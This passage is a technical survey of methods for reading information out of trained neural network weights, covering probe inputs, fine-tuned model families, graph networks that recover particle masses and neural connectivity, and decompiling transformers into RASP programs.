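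Ma and colleagues trained their metanetworks on networks of one small width and tested them on wider, independently trained networks. The metanetworks had to identify the picture in an INR or predict an image classifier's accuracy. With the matrix-product design and μP, scores barely changed, even at 42 times the training width. Scores fell clearly without either, though the modifications still helped on conventionally trained networks.

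A laboratory that trains its own networks could save money by fitting the translator on many narrow pendulum networks and applying it to a few wide ones. The theory requires the wide networks to be trained with the same optimizer, kind of data and number of steps as the narrow ones, with the settings scaled by μP. Networks downloaded from elsewhere rarely meet those conditions. The method also doesn't cover networks with more layers than those used to fit the translator.

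### Responses to probe inputs

For the sine waves, there is a much easier way to get $a$ and $b$ than reading 1,153 parameters. Run the INR at $x = 0.3$ and $x = 0.6$. Because $\sin(0.6b) = 2\sin(0.3b)\cos(0.3b)$, the two outputs give

$$\cos(0.3\,b) = \frac{f(0.6)}{2 f(0.3)}$$

For frequencies between 0 and 10, $0.3b$ lies between 0 and 3, where every value has a different cosine, so this fixes $b$. The amplitude is then $f(0.3)/\sin(0.3b)$. If $a = 4$ and $b = 5$, the outputs are 3.990 and 0.564, the cosine is 0.0707, and the formulas return 5 and 4. An error of 0.01 in both outputs moves the estimate of $b$ by only about 0.005. (The estimate is less stable near the ends of the frequency range and for very small amplitudes, where a few more probe inputs help.)

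Using two probe inputs and a formula therefore works far better than anything in the table above. The sine-wave experiment is useful for comparing methods of reading weights, but it is not a good way to find a wave's frequency.

Often there is no such formula. ProbeGen (Kahana and colleagues, 2025) learns the probe inputs by gradient descent, together with the network that converts the responses into an estimate. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with HiddenProbe, which also records every hidden unit's activations. Each unit then has a list of responses, one per probe input, and HiddenProbe treats the units of a layer as an unordered set.

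These are the shares of INRs whose picture each method named correctly:

| Method | What it uses | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DWSNets (2023) | Weights | 86% | 67% | – |
| ScaleGMN (2024) | Weights, as a graph | 97% | 81% | 39% |
| ProbeGen (2025) | Outputs | 98% | 88% | 57% |
| HiddenProbe (2026) | Outputs and activations | 99% | 89% | 58% |

ScaleGMN is a graph metanetwork that also accounts for scaling and sign-flip symmetries, which probably explains part of its lead over DWSNets. Sarangi and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers, so the conditions may differ somewhat, but the advantage of probing on CIFAR-10 is too large for that to explain. On a version of CIFAR-10 with additional INRs, a transformer that takes weights as input scored highest, at 63% to HiddenProbe's 61%.

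Hidden activations add only about one percentage point on these INRs. They help more in predicting the accuracy of image classifiers. On networks trained to recognise house numbers, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.96 for HiddenProbe, 0.93 for the best method that reads weights, and 0.87 for ProbeGen. HiddenProbe could also match ProbeGen with at most half as many probe inputs.

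Even 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, because running the INR at all 1,024 pixel positions returns the picture itself, and ordinary image classifiers have exceeded 95% on CIFAR-10 for years. Learned probe inputs are useful when a network is slow to run or when nobody knows which inputs are informative, and neither is true of a small INR.

### How many probe inputs fix a network

The sine waves needed only two probe inputs because they differ in only two variables. Sarangi and colleagues asked how many inputs it takes to determine a network's entire function without knowing anything about the system. Their main theorem covers networks with analytic activations, such as tanh and the sine, whose behaviour on any short stretch determines them everywhere. For such a network with $q$ parameters, almost any $2q + 1$ probe inputs are enough, meaning that two parameter settings that give the same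 outputs at those inputs give the same outputs at every input. For the pendulum network with 353 parameters and tanh, 707 inputs are enough.

The number $2q+1$ comes from counting dimensions. A pair of parameter settings consists of $2q$ numbers. If the two settings compute different functions, a probe input distinguishes them unless both give the same output there. Equal outputs impose an equation on the pair, so each new probe input generally lowers the dimension of the set of undistinguished pairs by at least one. After $2q$ inputs, at most isolated pairs remain, and one more input distinguishes the two settings in each of them.

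This is close to the lowest possible number. Sarangi and colleagues construct networks with sine activations for which $2q - 2$ inputs fail across a whole region of possible choices.

Far fewer inputs are enough if one also records the hidden activations. The number needed is then one more than the width of the widest layer, not counting the output layer, or 17 for the pendulum network. Since tanh never takes the same value twice, a unit's activation determines the sum that went into it. Each probe input therefore gives one linear equation in the unit's weights and bias, with the previous layer's activations as coefficients. A unit with 16 incoming weights and a bias has 17 unknowns, so it needs 17 equations. Solving these equations layer by layer recovers the parameters themselves, for almost all parameter settings. The method doesn't work for sine activations, because the sine repeats its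 values.

The reduction is larger in transformers. For one attention layer with 64 input dimensions, four heads and the usual sizes, $2q + 1$ is about 33,000, but 577 well-chosen probe inputs of different lengths are enough to determine the function. The theorem also covers stacks of these layers if one records each layer's output, but it doesn't cover the other components of a transformer.

ReLU networks are different. Consider the function

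$$g(x) = \max(0,\, x-c+\varepsilon) - 2\max(0,\, x-c) + \max(0,\, x-c-\varepsilon)$$

which takes three hidden units. It is zero everywhere except between $c - \varepsilon$ and $c + \varepsilon$, where it rises to a peak of height ε and falls again, like a pointed hat. Suppose the probe inputs are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With $c = 0.55$, a hat with ε = 0.02 and one with ε = 0.04 both return zero at all 11 inputs, but at 0.55 they return 0.02 and 0.04. Adding probe inputs doesn't help, because a narrower hat always fits between them. So no finite set of probe inputs can determine every ReLU network.

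An approximate result still holds. With enough random probe inputs, any network that agrees with the original on all of them very probably agrees with it on all but a small share of inputs. For 95% confidence that a pendulum network with ReLU differs from the original on at most 5% of inputs, the paper's formula requires about 1.6 million probe inputs, or 450,000 with hidden activations. These are worst-case bounds, and learned methods work with far fewer. Sarangi and colleagues tested between 16 and 256.

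### Is there a reason to read the weights at all?

If the function determines the true variables, in principle there is not. Sarangi and colleagues also prove that, for analytic networks with bounded inputs and parameters, the outputs at $2q + 1$ probe inputs are enough to approximate any continuous property of the function to any accuracy.

Another argument against both reading and probing is that a network trained separately on one pendulum gets all its information about that pendulum from the recordings. Probing the network roughly reproduces those recordings, with some errors added. An experimenter who still has the recordings can therefore, in principle, estimate the mass at least as well from them directly. This is less of a concern for shared networks, which can combine a short recording of a new pendulum with what they learned from others.

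Translating separate networks makes sense when the recordings are gone or private, or when one wants the response to an input that nobody recorded but that lies within the range of training. Reading the weights instead of probing has narrower uses:

- The variable may be a property of the training and not of the function, like the settings that Eilertsen and colleagues predicted.
- The function may have a feature that probes are likely to miss. The weights and biases of the hat show directly that something happens at 0.55.
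- The network may be so large that running it on many inputs for thousands of models is expensive.

Large models are where most of the recent work has gone.

### Large models with a common ancestor

Most people who publish a large model didn't train it from scratch. They fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they continued training it on their own data. Of the models on the website Hugging Face that name their starting point, over 70% belong to families of at least 100 models.

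Within such a family, one layer can be enough to identify differences in training data. ProbeX (Horwitz et al., 2025) multiplies the weight matrix $W$ of a single layer by a matrix $U$ of learned probe inputs. The product $WU$ contains the layer's responses to those inputs, so the rest of the model doesn't have to run. A later method, MVProbe, adds the responses of the transposed matrix $W^\top$ and of the products $W^\top W$ and $WW^\top$.

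*The Reference Matters* changes only the probe's input. All members of a family start from the same weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ and differ only in how fine-tuning has moved them, so the method probes the displacement $W - W_{\text{pre}}$. A refined version instead subtracts a learned reference, which starts at the average of the family's training models and changes during training.

The main test was to recover which classes a classifier had been trained on. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of pictures, and each model was fine-tuned on a random 50 of them. For every class, the translator had to decide whether it was among the 50, so guessing gives 50%. The columns stand for families with four different ancestors:

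| Input | ResNet | SupViT | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics of all weights | 65.8% | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| One layer, raw weights (MVProbe) | 91.1% | 92.4% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| One layer minus the ancestor | 96.8% | 95.9% | 83.8% | 77.9% |
| One layer minus a learned reference | 97.3% | 96.5% | 85.2% | 79.1% |

The last three families had 2,988 models in total. Validation and testing used 895 of them, which left about 700 training models per family. Subtracting the ancestor cuts the errors for ResNet by almost two thirds but makes no difference for DINO, where only the learned reference helps.

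It is odd that subtracting a constant matters, since a linear regression with an intercept would absorb it. A trainable offset added to the translator's responses could in principle have done the same job, but adding one for ResNet, starting from zero, left accuracy at 91.1%. Subtracting a random matrix of the same size as the ancestor also changed little. So the translator could represent the better solution all along, but gradient descent finds it only when the large shared part of the weights has already been removed.

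The method depends on knowing which family a model belongs to. In this collection, a standard clustering algorithm perfectly separated the three families that share an architecture, using only their weights. When the team mixed 5% wrong models into each family, accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 percentage points, and with 10% it fell by 3.6 to 5.3.

The same paper includes fine-tuned versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, each trained on pictures of one class out of 1,000. The translator matched each model's displacement to a numerical representation of the class name. It picked the right class for 99.0% of models from the 850 classes used to fit it, choosing among those 850, and for 98.5% of models from the other 150, choosing among those 150. The 98.5% may be slightly too high, because the team selected the final version of the translator using validation models from largely the same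 150 classes.

### Giving pendulum networks a common start

A laboratory can create such a family by training one pendulum network and fine-tuning a copy for each pendulum. The units keep their original order, at least for small changes, which removes most of the permutation problem.

The first training step shows what else this gains. Let $\theta_0$ be the common starting parameters and $\eta$ the step size, and suppose that every pendulum goes through the same motions $x_i$. Gradient descent on half the summed squared error moves the parameters by

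$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 = -\eta \sum_i \left(f(x_i;\theta_0) - u_i\right) \nabla f(x_i;\theta_0)$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how the output responds to each parameter. The only quantity here that differs between pendulums is the torque, $u_i = I\ddot q_i + m g \sin q_i$. Substituting it gives

$$\theta_1 - \theta_0 = c + I\,v_1 + m\,v_2$$

with the same three vectors $c$, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for every pendulum. Although the displacement has 353 entries, it depends on inertia and mass in a perfectly linear way. Unless $v_1$ and $v_2$ are proportional, three labelled pendulums are enough to fit an exact translator, provided their values of $I$ and $m$ don't lie on one line.

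From the second step on, the gradient is taken at a different point for each pendulum, so the relation starts to become nonlinear. How nonlinear it becomes over thousands of steps has to be measured, and *The Reference Matters* tests image models, not physical systems. Starting from a network that already imitates an average pendulum well should help, because training then has to change each copy less.

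## Recovering the properties of individual particles and neurons

The particle model of Allier and colleagues, in which one network imitates a whole system and each particle has two learned numbers of its own, is a graph neural network. Its nodes stand for particles, and an edge joins any two particles close enough to affect each other. For gravity, the network predicts the acceleration of particle $i$ by adding up one pull per neighbour:

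$$\ddot{x}_i = \sum_j f(a_j,\ d_{ij},\ x_j - x_i)$$

Here $f$ is the shared network and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two particles. The embedding $a_j$ is particle $j$'s pair of learned numbers, which stay the same throughout the recording. (The paper puts $a_i$ in this formula. In its simulation the pull depends on the mass of particle $j$, so this is presumably a slip.)

Suppose particle A has a mass of 1 and particle B a mass of 3. At a distance of 0.1, the simulated pull $m/d^2$ is 100 for A and 300 for B. All embeddings start with the same value, so $f$ at first returns the same pull for both, and its best prediction is 200. Reducing the error further requires different embeddings for A and B, so gradient descent moves the embeddings apart until they reflect the difference in mass.

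This works only because $f$ receives no other input that could distinguish A from B. If it also received absolute positions and the time, it could memorize each particle's path without using the masses.

### Forces from messages, masses from orbits

The method has two direct predecessors. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) simulated groups of four or eight particles and gave a graph network their masses and charges. The network computed a message for each pair, added up the messages arriving at each particle, and computed the particle's acceleration from the sum. The team wanted to know whether the messages were forces.

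When each message had as many components as space has dimensions, the messages closely matched linear combinations of the true force components, with an R² of at least 0.947 in all eight tests. With 100 components and no restriction, R² never exceeded 0.036. Penalizing large messages also worked in six of the tests but failed completely for charged particles.

Each message has to be linear in the force because the network adds the messages up. Suppose each message were the square of the force. Forces of 1 and 3 would give a total of 10, and so would two forces of √5. But the net forces are 4 and 4.47, so the network couldn't predict both accelerations correctly. If each message is a fixed multiple of the force, the sum is always the same multiple of the net force. The multiple is arbitrary, as the mixing matrix was in CAMEL.

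To find the force law, Cranmer and colleagues used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula. The program combines variables, constants and operations at random, keeps the formulas that fit well for their length, and alters them again. It then picks the formula at which the error drops most, on a logarithmic scale, for each unit of added complexity. Say the best formulas with 5, 7 and 12 symbols have errors of 0.1, 0.001 and 0.0009. The step to 7 symbols gains 2.3 per symbol and the step to 12 only 0.02, so the program chooses the formula with 7. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, one message component came out as

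$$\frac{(0.021\,\Delta x - 0.077\,\Delta y)\,m_2}{r^3}$$

which has the right dependence on distance and mass, with arbitrary coefficients for the directions.

Training a network first makes the search for a formula manageable. If a law combines two unknown functions and each has a billion candidate formulas, a direct search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations. Fitting a formula to each learned function separately reduces this to two billion candidates. The formula can also be more reliable than the network. In a simulation of dark matter, the team trained on the less dense regions and tested on the densest. The formula's error on the densest regions was 0.089, compared with 0.142 for the network, although the network had fitted the training data better.

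Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, made the masses unknown as well. They used 30 years of real positions and velocities for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Each body had one learned number $v_i$, and the network computed a force $e_{ij}$ for each pair:

$$\ddot{x}_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_j e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = -e_{ji}$$

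These equations impose Newton's second and third laws, so $v_i$ can be read as a mass. They don't set its scale, because multiplying every $v_i$ and every force by ten would leave the accelerations unchanged. Lemos and colleagues therefore fixed the Sun's $v_i$ at 1, and the network could learn only masses relative to the Sun's.

Symbolic regression on the learned force returned Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses had a mean error of 9.1%, which fell to 1.6% when the team replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again. (The training and the plots use the logarithm of mass. If the percentages do too, the errors are much larger than they look: for a moon with a ten-billionth of the Sun's mass, 9.1% would mean a factor of eight and 1.6% a factor of 1.4.)

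The mass estimates were least accurate for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A planet's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the motion of its neighbours.

### From embeddings to true values

Allier and colleagues replaced the single number with a two-number embedding and dropped the assumption that it acts as a mass, so the embedding's axes have no predefined meaning. One could use labelled particles to fit a mapping from embeddings to masses, but the team mostly used a method that needs no labels. They put each particle's embedding into the learned function, recorded the output over a range of inputs, and analysed the resulting curve. The curve's units aren't arbitrary because they come from the recorded motion.

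If the particles fall into a few types, it is enough to cluster them by grouping those whose embeddings, or whose curves, lie close together. This sorts the particles into types but doesn't name the types. Allier and colleagues also used clustering during training. Every five passes through the data, they replaced each embedding with the median of its group and continued training from there.

When a property varies continuously and the form of the equation is known, ordinary regression on the curve gives the property's value. In the wave simulation, for example, the learned response is a straight line whose slope is the local wave coefficient. If the form is unknown, symbolic regression has to find it. For a particle of mass 0.5, it returned roughly $0.5/d^2$, where the coefficient is the mass.

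| Simulated system | Parts | What was recovered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction and repulsion | 4,800 particles | 3 types | Clustering | Accuracy 1.00 |
| The same | 4,800 particles | 64 types | Clustering | Accuracy 0.78 |
| Gravity | 960 particles | Masses | Symbolic regression | R² 1.00 |
| Electric charges | 960 particles | 3 charges | Symbolic regression | Within 0.02 |
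| Flocking | 1,792 particles | 16 to 64 types | Clustering | Accuracy about 1.00 |
| Waves | 10,000 mesh points | Wave coefficients | Regression | R² 0.95 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 10,000 mesh points | 31 coefficients | Regression | R² 1.00 |
| Signalling network | About 1,000 nodes | 17,865 connection strengths | Direct comparison | R² 1.0 |

The scores for gravity exclude outliers. There was one outlier when the masses varied continuously. For flocking, symbolic regression failed to find the rule, but once the team supplied the correct formula, regression recovered its three coefficients for nearly all types.

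Recovering the charges took an extra step. The force between two particles depends only on the product of their charges, so symbolic regression returned products, and the team then searched for charges that would produce them. Charges of −1, 1 and 2 give the products −2, −1, 1, 2 and 4. Reversing every sign, to 1, −1 and −2, gives the same products, so the motion doesn't determine the overall sign and someone has to choose it.

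The gravity network yielded accurate masses even though its long forecasts were inaccurate. When it ran on its own output for 2,000 steps, the typical position error grew to about 1.0, well beyond the 0.3 distance within which the simulated particles interact, although the overall pattern still looked right. Small errors in each step accumulate over a long forecast, whereas the mass estimate averages over many steps.

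Random errors in the training targets did little harm. Allier and colleagues multiplied each target acceleration or velocity by $1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ was random with a standard deviation of up to 0.3 for charges, 0.4 for gravity and 0.5 for attraction and repulsion. This is a mild test because the positions stayed exact and the errors average out.

Missing particles were a much bigger problem. Hiding 10% of them in the attraction–repulsion system cut the accuracy of classifying particles by type to 0.67, because the network had to fit motion caused by particles that weren't in its data. Adding "ghost" particles to the model brought accuracy back to 0.98, though performance began to fall again when around 30% of the particles were missing. Ghost particles didn't noticeably help in the gravity and charge systems.

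### Simulated neurons

In a network of neurons, the connections matter as much as the properties of each cell. Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, simulated 1,000 neurons whose activity $x_i$ follows

$$\dot{x}_i = -\frac{x_i}{\tau_i} + s_i \tanh(x_i) + g\sum_j W_{ij}\tanh(x_j)$$

The four types of neuron differ in $\tau_i$, which sets how fast activity fades, and $s_i$, which sets how strongly a neuron excites itself. Both affect only the neuron's own response, so the embedding has to encode them. The million connection weights $W_{ij}$ are separate learned parameters.

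The learned weights matched the true ones with an R² of 1.00, given the true value of the common factor $g$. Clustering identified every neuron's type. For the type with the response $-x + \tanh(x)$, symbolic regression returned $-0.998x + \tanh(x) - 0.0016$. The method also recovered all 64 million weights of an 8,000-neuron network with moderate noise. When the team gave all neurons the same fixed embedding, R² for the weights fell to 0.92 and long forecasts became much worse.

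Symbolic regression was less reliable when the signal depended on both the sending and the receiving neuron. For one pair of types, the true function was $\tanh(0.5x) - 0.040x$ and the program returned $0.67\tanh(x)$. At $x = 2$ the values are close, 0.68 and 0.65, but at $x = 1$ they are 0.42 and 0.51. The returned formula also omits the linear term, so a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about the mechanism.

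### The fly visual system

The most ambitious test so far uses a simulated part of the fruit fly's brain. The simulator comes from *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), which combined the measured wiring of the fly's motion pathways with cell properties that nobody had measured and that training had to supply. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld, in *Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity*, took 13,741 of its neurons, of 65 types, with 434,112 connections between them. The voltage $v_i$ of each neuron follows

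$$\tau_i \dot{v}_i = -v_i + V_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\max(0, v_j) + I_i + \text{noise}$$

where $V_i$ is the resting potential and $I_i$ the visual input. The graph network received the voltages, the visual input and a list of which neurons connect to which. It had to learn the connection weights, an embedding for each neuron, a function $g$ for the signal a neuron sends, and a function $f$ for how a neuron responds to what it receives.

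The learned weights can't be compared directly with the true ones. Doubling all the weights leaving a neuron and halving the signal it sends doesn't change the network's predictions. Neither does tripling the weights entering a neuron and making it respond a third as strongly. This is the scaling symmetry of ReLU units in another form.

The correction, which the team explains in *GNN Results*, uses three slopes measured over each neuron's normal range of activity:

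- $s_g$, how steeply the sender's signal rises with its voltage
- $f_{\text{in}}$, how strongly the receiver's rate of change responds to the summed input
- $s_f$, how the receiver's rate of change depends on its own voltage

The corrected weight is

$$W^{\text{corr}} = -\frac{\widehat{W}\, f_{\text{in}}\, s_g}{s_f}$$

The correction works because dividing the simulator's equation by $\tau$ gives the receiver's own voltage the coefficient $-1/\tau$ and an active sender's voltage the coefficient $W/\tau$. The product in the numerator estimates $W/\tau$, and dividing by $-s_f$ removes the $1/\tau$. For example, if a connection has $W = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$, then $W/\tau = 4$ and $s_f = -2$. The network might learn $\widehat{W} = 10$ with $s_g = 0.2$ and $f_{\text{in}} = 2$, or $\widehat{W} = 1$ with $s_g = 2$ and $f_{\text{in}} = 2$. The corrected weight is 2 in both cases. The correction doesn't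 use the true weights, but it does require knowing the form of the simulator's equation.

These are the R² values after correction, for three levels of random disturbance in the simulated voltages:

| Variable | No noise | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Time constants τ | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Resting potentials | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

Noise improves every score, probably because without it, only the visual input drives the neurons, and many of their voltages rise and fall together. If two sending neurons always have the same voltage, weights of 3 and 1 have the same effect on the receiving neuron as weights of 2 and 2. Random disturbances that hit each neuron separately make the two cases distinguishable.

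Resting potentials are the hardest to recover because a constant added to the signals that a neuron receives has the same effect as a higher resting potential, and the correction for slopes doesn't remove that constant. The project's overview gives 0.98 instead of 0.79 for the highest noise level, without explaining the difference. It also reports that clustering assigned 91% of neurons to the right type.

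According to *FlyHack* (2026), a study of the same simulator, the simulator's connection strengths depend on only 604 adjustable scale factors, one for each pair of connected cell types. Although the graph network wasn't given this information and learned each weight separately, its high R² for the weights may largely reflect differences between types of connection. A real brain could vary more from one synapse to the next.

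Errors in the measurements make recovery worse, the opposite of the effect of noise in the neurons themselves. The network learns from the rate at which voltage changes, which is calculated by dividing the small difference between two readings by a short time step. This magnifies even slight reading errors. When *Robustness to Measurement Noise* raised the reading error from 0.02 to 0.10, R² for the weights fell from 0.96 to 0.76, and the learned weights shrank to about half their true size. R² for resting potentials fell from 0.46 to 0.01.

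Results also depended on the random start. Before tuning, about a quarter of the runs at the highest noise level ended with an R² near 0.20 for the weights, while the rest exceeded 0.99. *Agentic Hyper-Parameter Optimization* describes how Claude Code, an AI coding agent, searched for better training settings over 600 rounds of experiments. With the best settings for the two noisy conditions, about 8% of runs still failed. The search scored each setting by comparing the learned weights with the true ones, which nobody could do for a real fly.

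Wiring diagrams of real brains contain mistakes, so *Robustness to Edge Removal* covers training with some true connections left off the list. R² for the remaining weights was 0.87 with 2% missing, 0.80 with 10% missing (the lowest value), and 0.84 with 20% missing. Given how much runs can differ, these figures probably show a general loss of accuracy rather than a trend.

*GNN Testing* tested the learned rules on a changed circuit by deleting half the connections in both the simulator and the trained network, without retraining the network. The network trained at the highest noise level then forecast the noise-free voltages of the reduced circuit with an average correlation of 0.97. A network that had only memorised typical activity would be unlikely to forecast them this accurately.

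### Towards real recordings

The planetary study is the only one of these to recover properties from real observations. Recovering them from brain recordings is harder because the recordings usually cover only some of the neurons. *Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) addresses this with a graph network that predicts activity and infers connections at the same time, using extra nodes to represent unobserved neurons.

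Another approach starts from large general-purpose models of neural activity, which weren't built with one node per neuron. *Latent Graph Learning in Generative Models of Neural Signals* compared the connections extracted from such models with the true ones in simulated circuits and found only modest agreement. This is consistent with the successful cases, where the designers gave the network a separate place for each property before training.

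## Recovering the program or strategy a network carries out

Some networks imitate a procedure, such as sorting a list or playing a game, so the translator has to recover a program or decision rule rather than a quantity such as a mass. An estimate of a mass can be slightly wrong and still be useful, but one wrong symbol can change what a whole program does. Labels are also harder to get, because no measurement gives the program inside a trained network the way a scale gives the mass of a pendulum. The first studies avoided this problem by starting with a program and building a network to match it.

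### RASP and Tracr

These networks are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as the letters of a word, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Attention heads move information between positions. Between attention steps, small ordinary neural networks change the numbers at each position separately.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP in 2021 as a programming language whose operations mirror these parts. The version that Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, describes has five operations:

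- Select compares every position with every other and records the matches in a table.
- SelectorWidth counts the matches for each position.
- Aggregate averages a sequence over the matches.
- Map applies a function to each entry of a sequence.
- SequenceMap applies a function to pairs of entries from two sequences.

Two lines are enough to count how often each letter of a word occurs:

```
same = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
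hist = SelectorWidth(same)
```

For "hello" the result is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, translates a RASP program, without training, into the weights of a transformer that computes exactly the same thing. Each possible value of each variable gets its own dimension in the residual stream, so one dimension represents "the token is h" and another represents "the count is 2". To count how often each letter occurs in a word, an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the matching letters and a marker at the start of the word. If the word has one h and two l's, the marker receives 1/2 of the attention from the h and 1/3 from each l. The small network that follows converts these fractions into counts of 1 and 2.

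Since a computer can write RASP programs at random, Tracr can produce as many labelled pairs of weights and programs as the available compute allows.

### Translators for compiled networks

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 pairs, each made up of a program and the transformer Tracr compiled from it. Their program generator starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions. It picks an operation at random, fills in the inputs from the available sequences, and adds the result to the pool. Later it starts removing sequences after using them, until a single output remains. They discarded programs that Tracr couldn't compile correctly or that took minutes to compile. The rest had 5 to 12 lines.

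The translator received each of a transformer's 8 to 42 weight matrices as a single list of numbers, labeled with the matrix's layer, head and role. It returned the program one symbol at a time, using four symbols per line for the operation and up to three inputs. Its design follows Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model.

The team tested the translator on 1,000 further programs in two ways. When predicting each symbol, the translator was given the correct preceding symbols in the first test and its own earlier output in the second.

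| Share of test programs | Given the correct beginning | Unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered exactly | 30% | 26% |
| Output runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| Output computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

Giving the translator lines of the program as help makes two of the scores worse, probably because a program's lines can often be written in more than one order. If the translator is following one order and receives lines from another, the next line it produces may not fit.

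The 73% is the fairer measure of success. In one test case, the true program took the absolute value of a count, while the translator's version replaced negative values with zero. These do the same thing because a count is never negative. Thurnherr and Riesen also suspect that different programs sometimes compile to identical weights, in which case no translator could determine the original program from the weights.

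However, matching the function of a random program may be easier than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program in the sample on all 1,000 inputs tried, and about 5% were exact duplicates. A higher share of the test programs probably has an exact copy in the much larger training set, and the paper doesn't mention removing such copies.

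Baker used longer programs, of up to 15 lines, and got 73% of the symbols right but only 0.4% of whole programs. Part of the difference from Thurnherr and Riesen's result may come from the design of Baker's translator, which predicted all the symbols at once and so couldn't base any symbol on the ones before it. A common mistake was to miss a Map. When operations can run in parallel, Tracr merges them into one block, which makes a Map's weights hard to tell apart from those of its neighbours.

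### From compiled weights to trained ones

Recovering a program from compiled weights doesn't really require a learned translator because, as Baker notes, one could write a fixed procedure that reverses Tracr. That procedure would be of little use on an ordinarily trained network, though. A learned translator is worth building only if it can be extended to trained networks, and there are three reasons to expect that to be difficult.

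Weight matrices compiled from a program are mostly zeros, with the other values in regular patterns, while matrices trained by gradient descent are dense and have no visible order.

The second problem is symmetry. Tracr always compiles a given program into the same weights. But as with CAMEL's features, an invertible matrix can mix the coordinates of the residual stream without changing the network's outputs. Training can end at any of these mixtures, while the compiled weights used to fit a translator include only one version of each program.

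Finally, the label may be wrong. There are many ways to sort a list, so a network trained on the outputs of one sorting program may well have learned a different one.

Baker moved toward trained networks in two stages. The first added a learned matrix that compresses the residual stream to half its size, so that values have to share dimensions. The second trained a new network from random weights, with each block learning to reproduce the output of the corresponding compiled block. Matching each block keeps the label correct but leaves the network much less freedom than ordinary training would.

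| Networks | Number for fitting | Symbols right | Programs with over 70% of symbols right | Whole programs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | About 900,000 | 73% | 58% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| Trained block by block | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

The 60% is weak evidence that the translator was reading trained weights, though Baker calls it impressive. Some symbols, such as the filler for unused inputs, are easy to guess without seeing any weights, and the thesis reports no score for a translator that just guesses a typical program. For about 80% of the programs in the last row, the translator got between 50% and 70% of the symbols right, which is roughly what this kind of guessing could produce. The number of networks also falls from row to row, so we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from the weights themselves.

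Each row had its own translator. Neither Baker nor Thurnherr and Riesen applied a translator fitted on compiled weights to trained weights, so this transfer remains untested.

### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert a transformer trained in the usual way into a dialect of RASP in three steps, without a translator or labels.

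1. **Rewrite.** Information can reach a position along many paths, for example directly from the token or through a particular head in the first layer. The method gives each path its own variable and multiplies the weight matrices along it. The resulting matrices mostly have rows and columns that stand for tokens or positions, such as how strongly an "a" attends to a "b". The arbitrary axes of the residual stream cancel out, much as scaling did when we multiplied the weights along each path of the trolley network.
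2. **Prune.** The method replaces parts of the program with constants and keeps each replacement that hardly changes the predictions. This is an intervention, because it alters the computation instead of just observing it.
3. **Simplify.** Where possible, it replaces the remaining matrices and functions with named ones from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position".

The first step is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalization, a rescaling that transformers apply to the residual stream. But it produces very long programs. For a network with four layers of four heads, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. Pruning reduced it to three lines, which average the tokens over all positions to get the share of each character, convert the shares into scores, and predict from the scores. The program for a one-layer network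 trained on the same task went from 56 lines to an equivalent three.

Huang and colleagues counted the conversion of a network into a program as successful if the two made the same predictions at every scored position for at least 90% of inputs. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Some networks still worked on the longer inputs for eight algorithmic tasks, including sorting and copying, and for 14 formal languages (sets of strings that follow a fixed rule). The method found a short program for all eight tasks and succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages. It failed on all six of the remaining tasks and languages, for which no network worked on the longer inputs.

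Several of the programs are easy to follow. To copy a string in which no token repeats, the network finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. For brackets nested at most four deep, it compares the shares of opening and closing brackets and allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are open.

The test partly explains the link between short programs and good performance on long inputs. The team compared each program with its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a program for a network that fails beyond 50 tokens would also have to reproduce the network's mistakes. When the team compared them only on training lengths, the method found programs for some of these networks but not others. A network can therefore do its task well on training lengths without containing a short program that this method can find.

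A failed conversion doesn't prove that there is no program, either. The conversion for brackets nested three deep failed because the network's layer normalization couldn't be made linear. The team also found two quite different programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats, which confirms that a task doesn't determine the program a network learns for it.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short program, because its training data are too varied. It may still contain short programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

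### Language models that read weights as text

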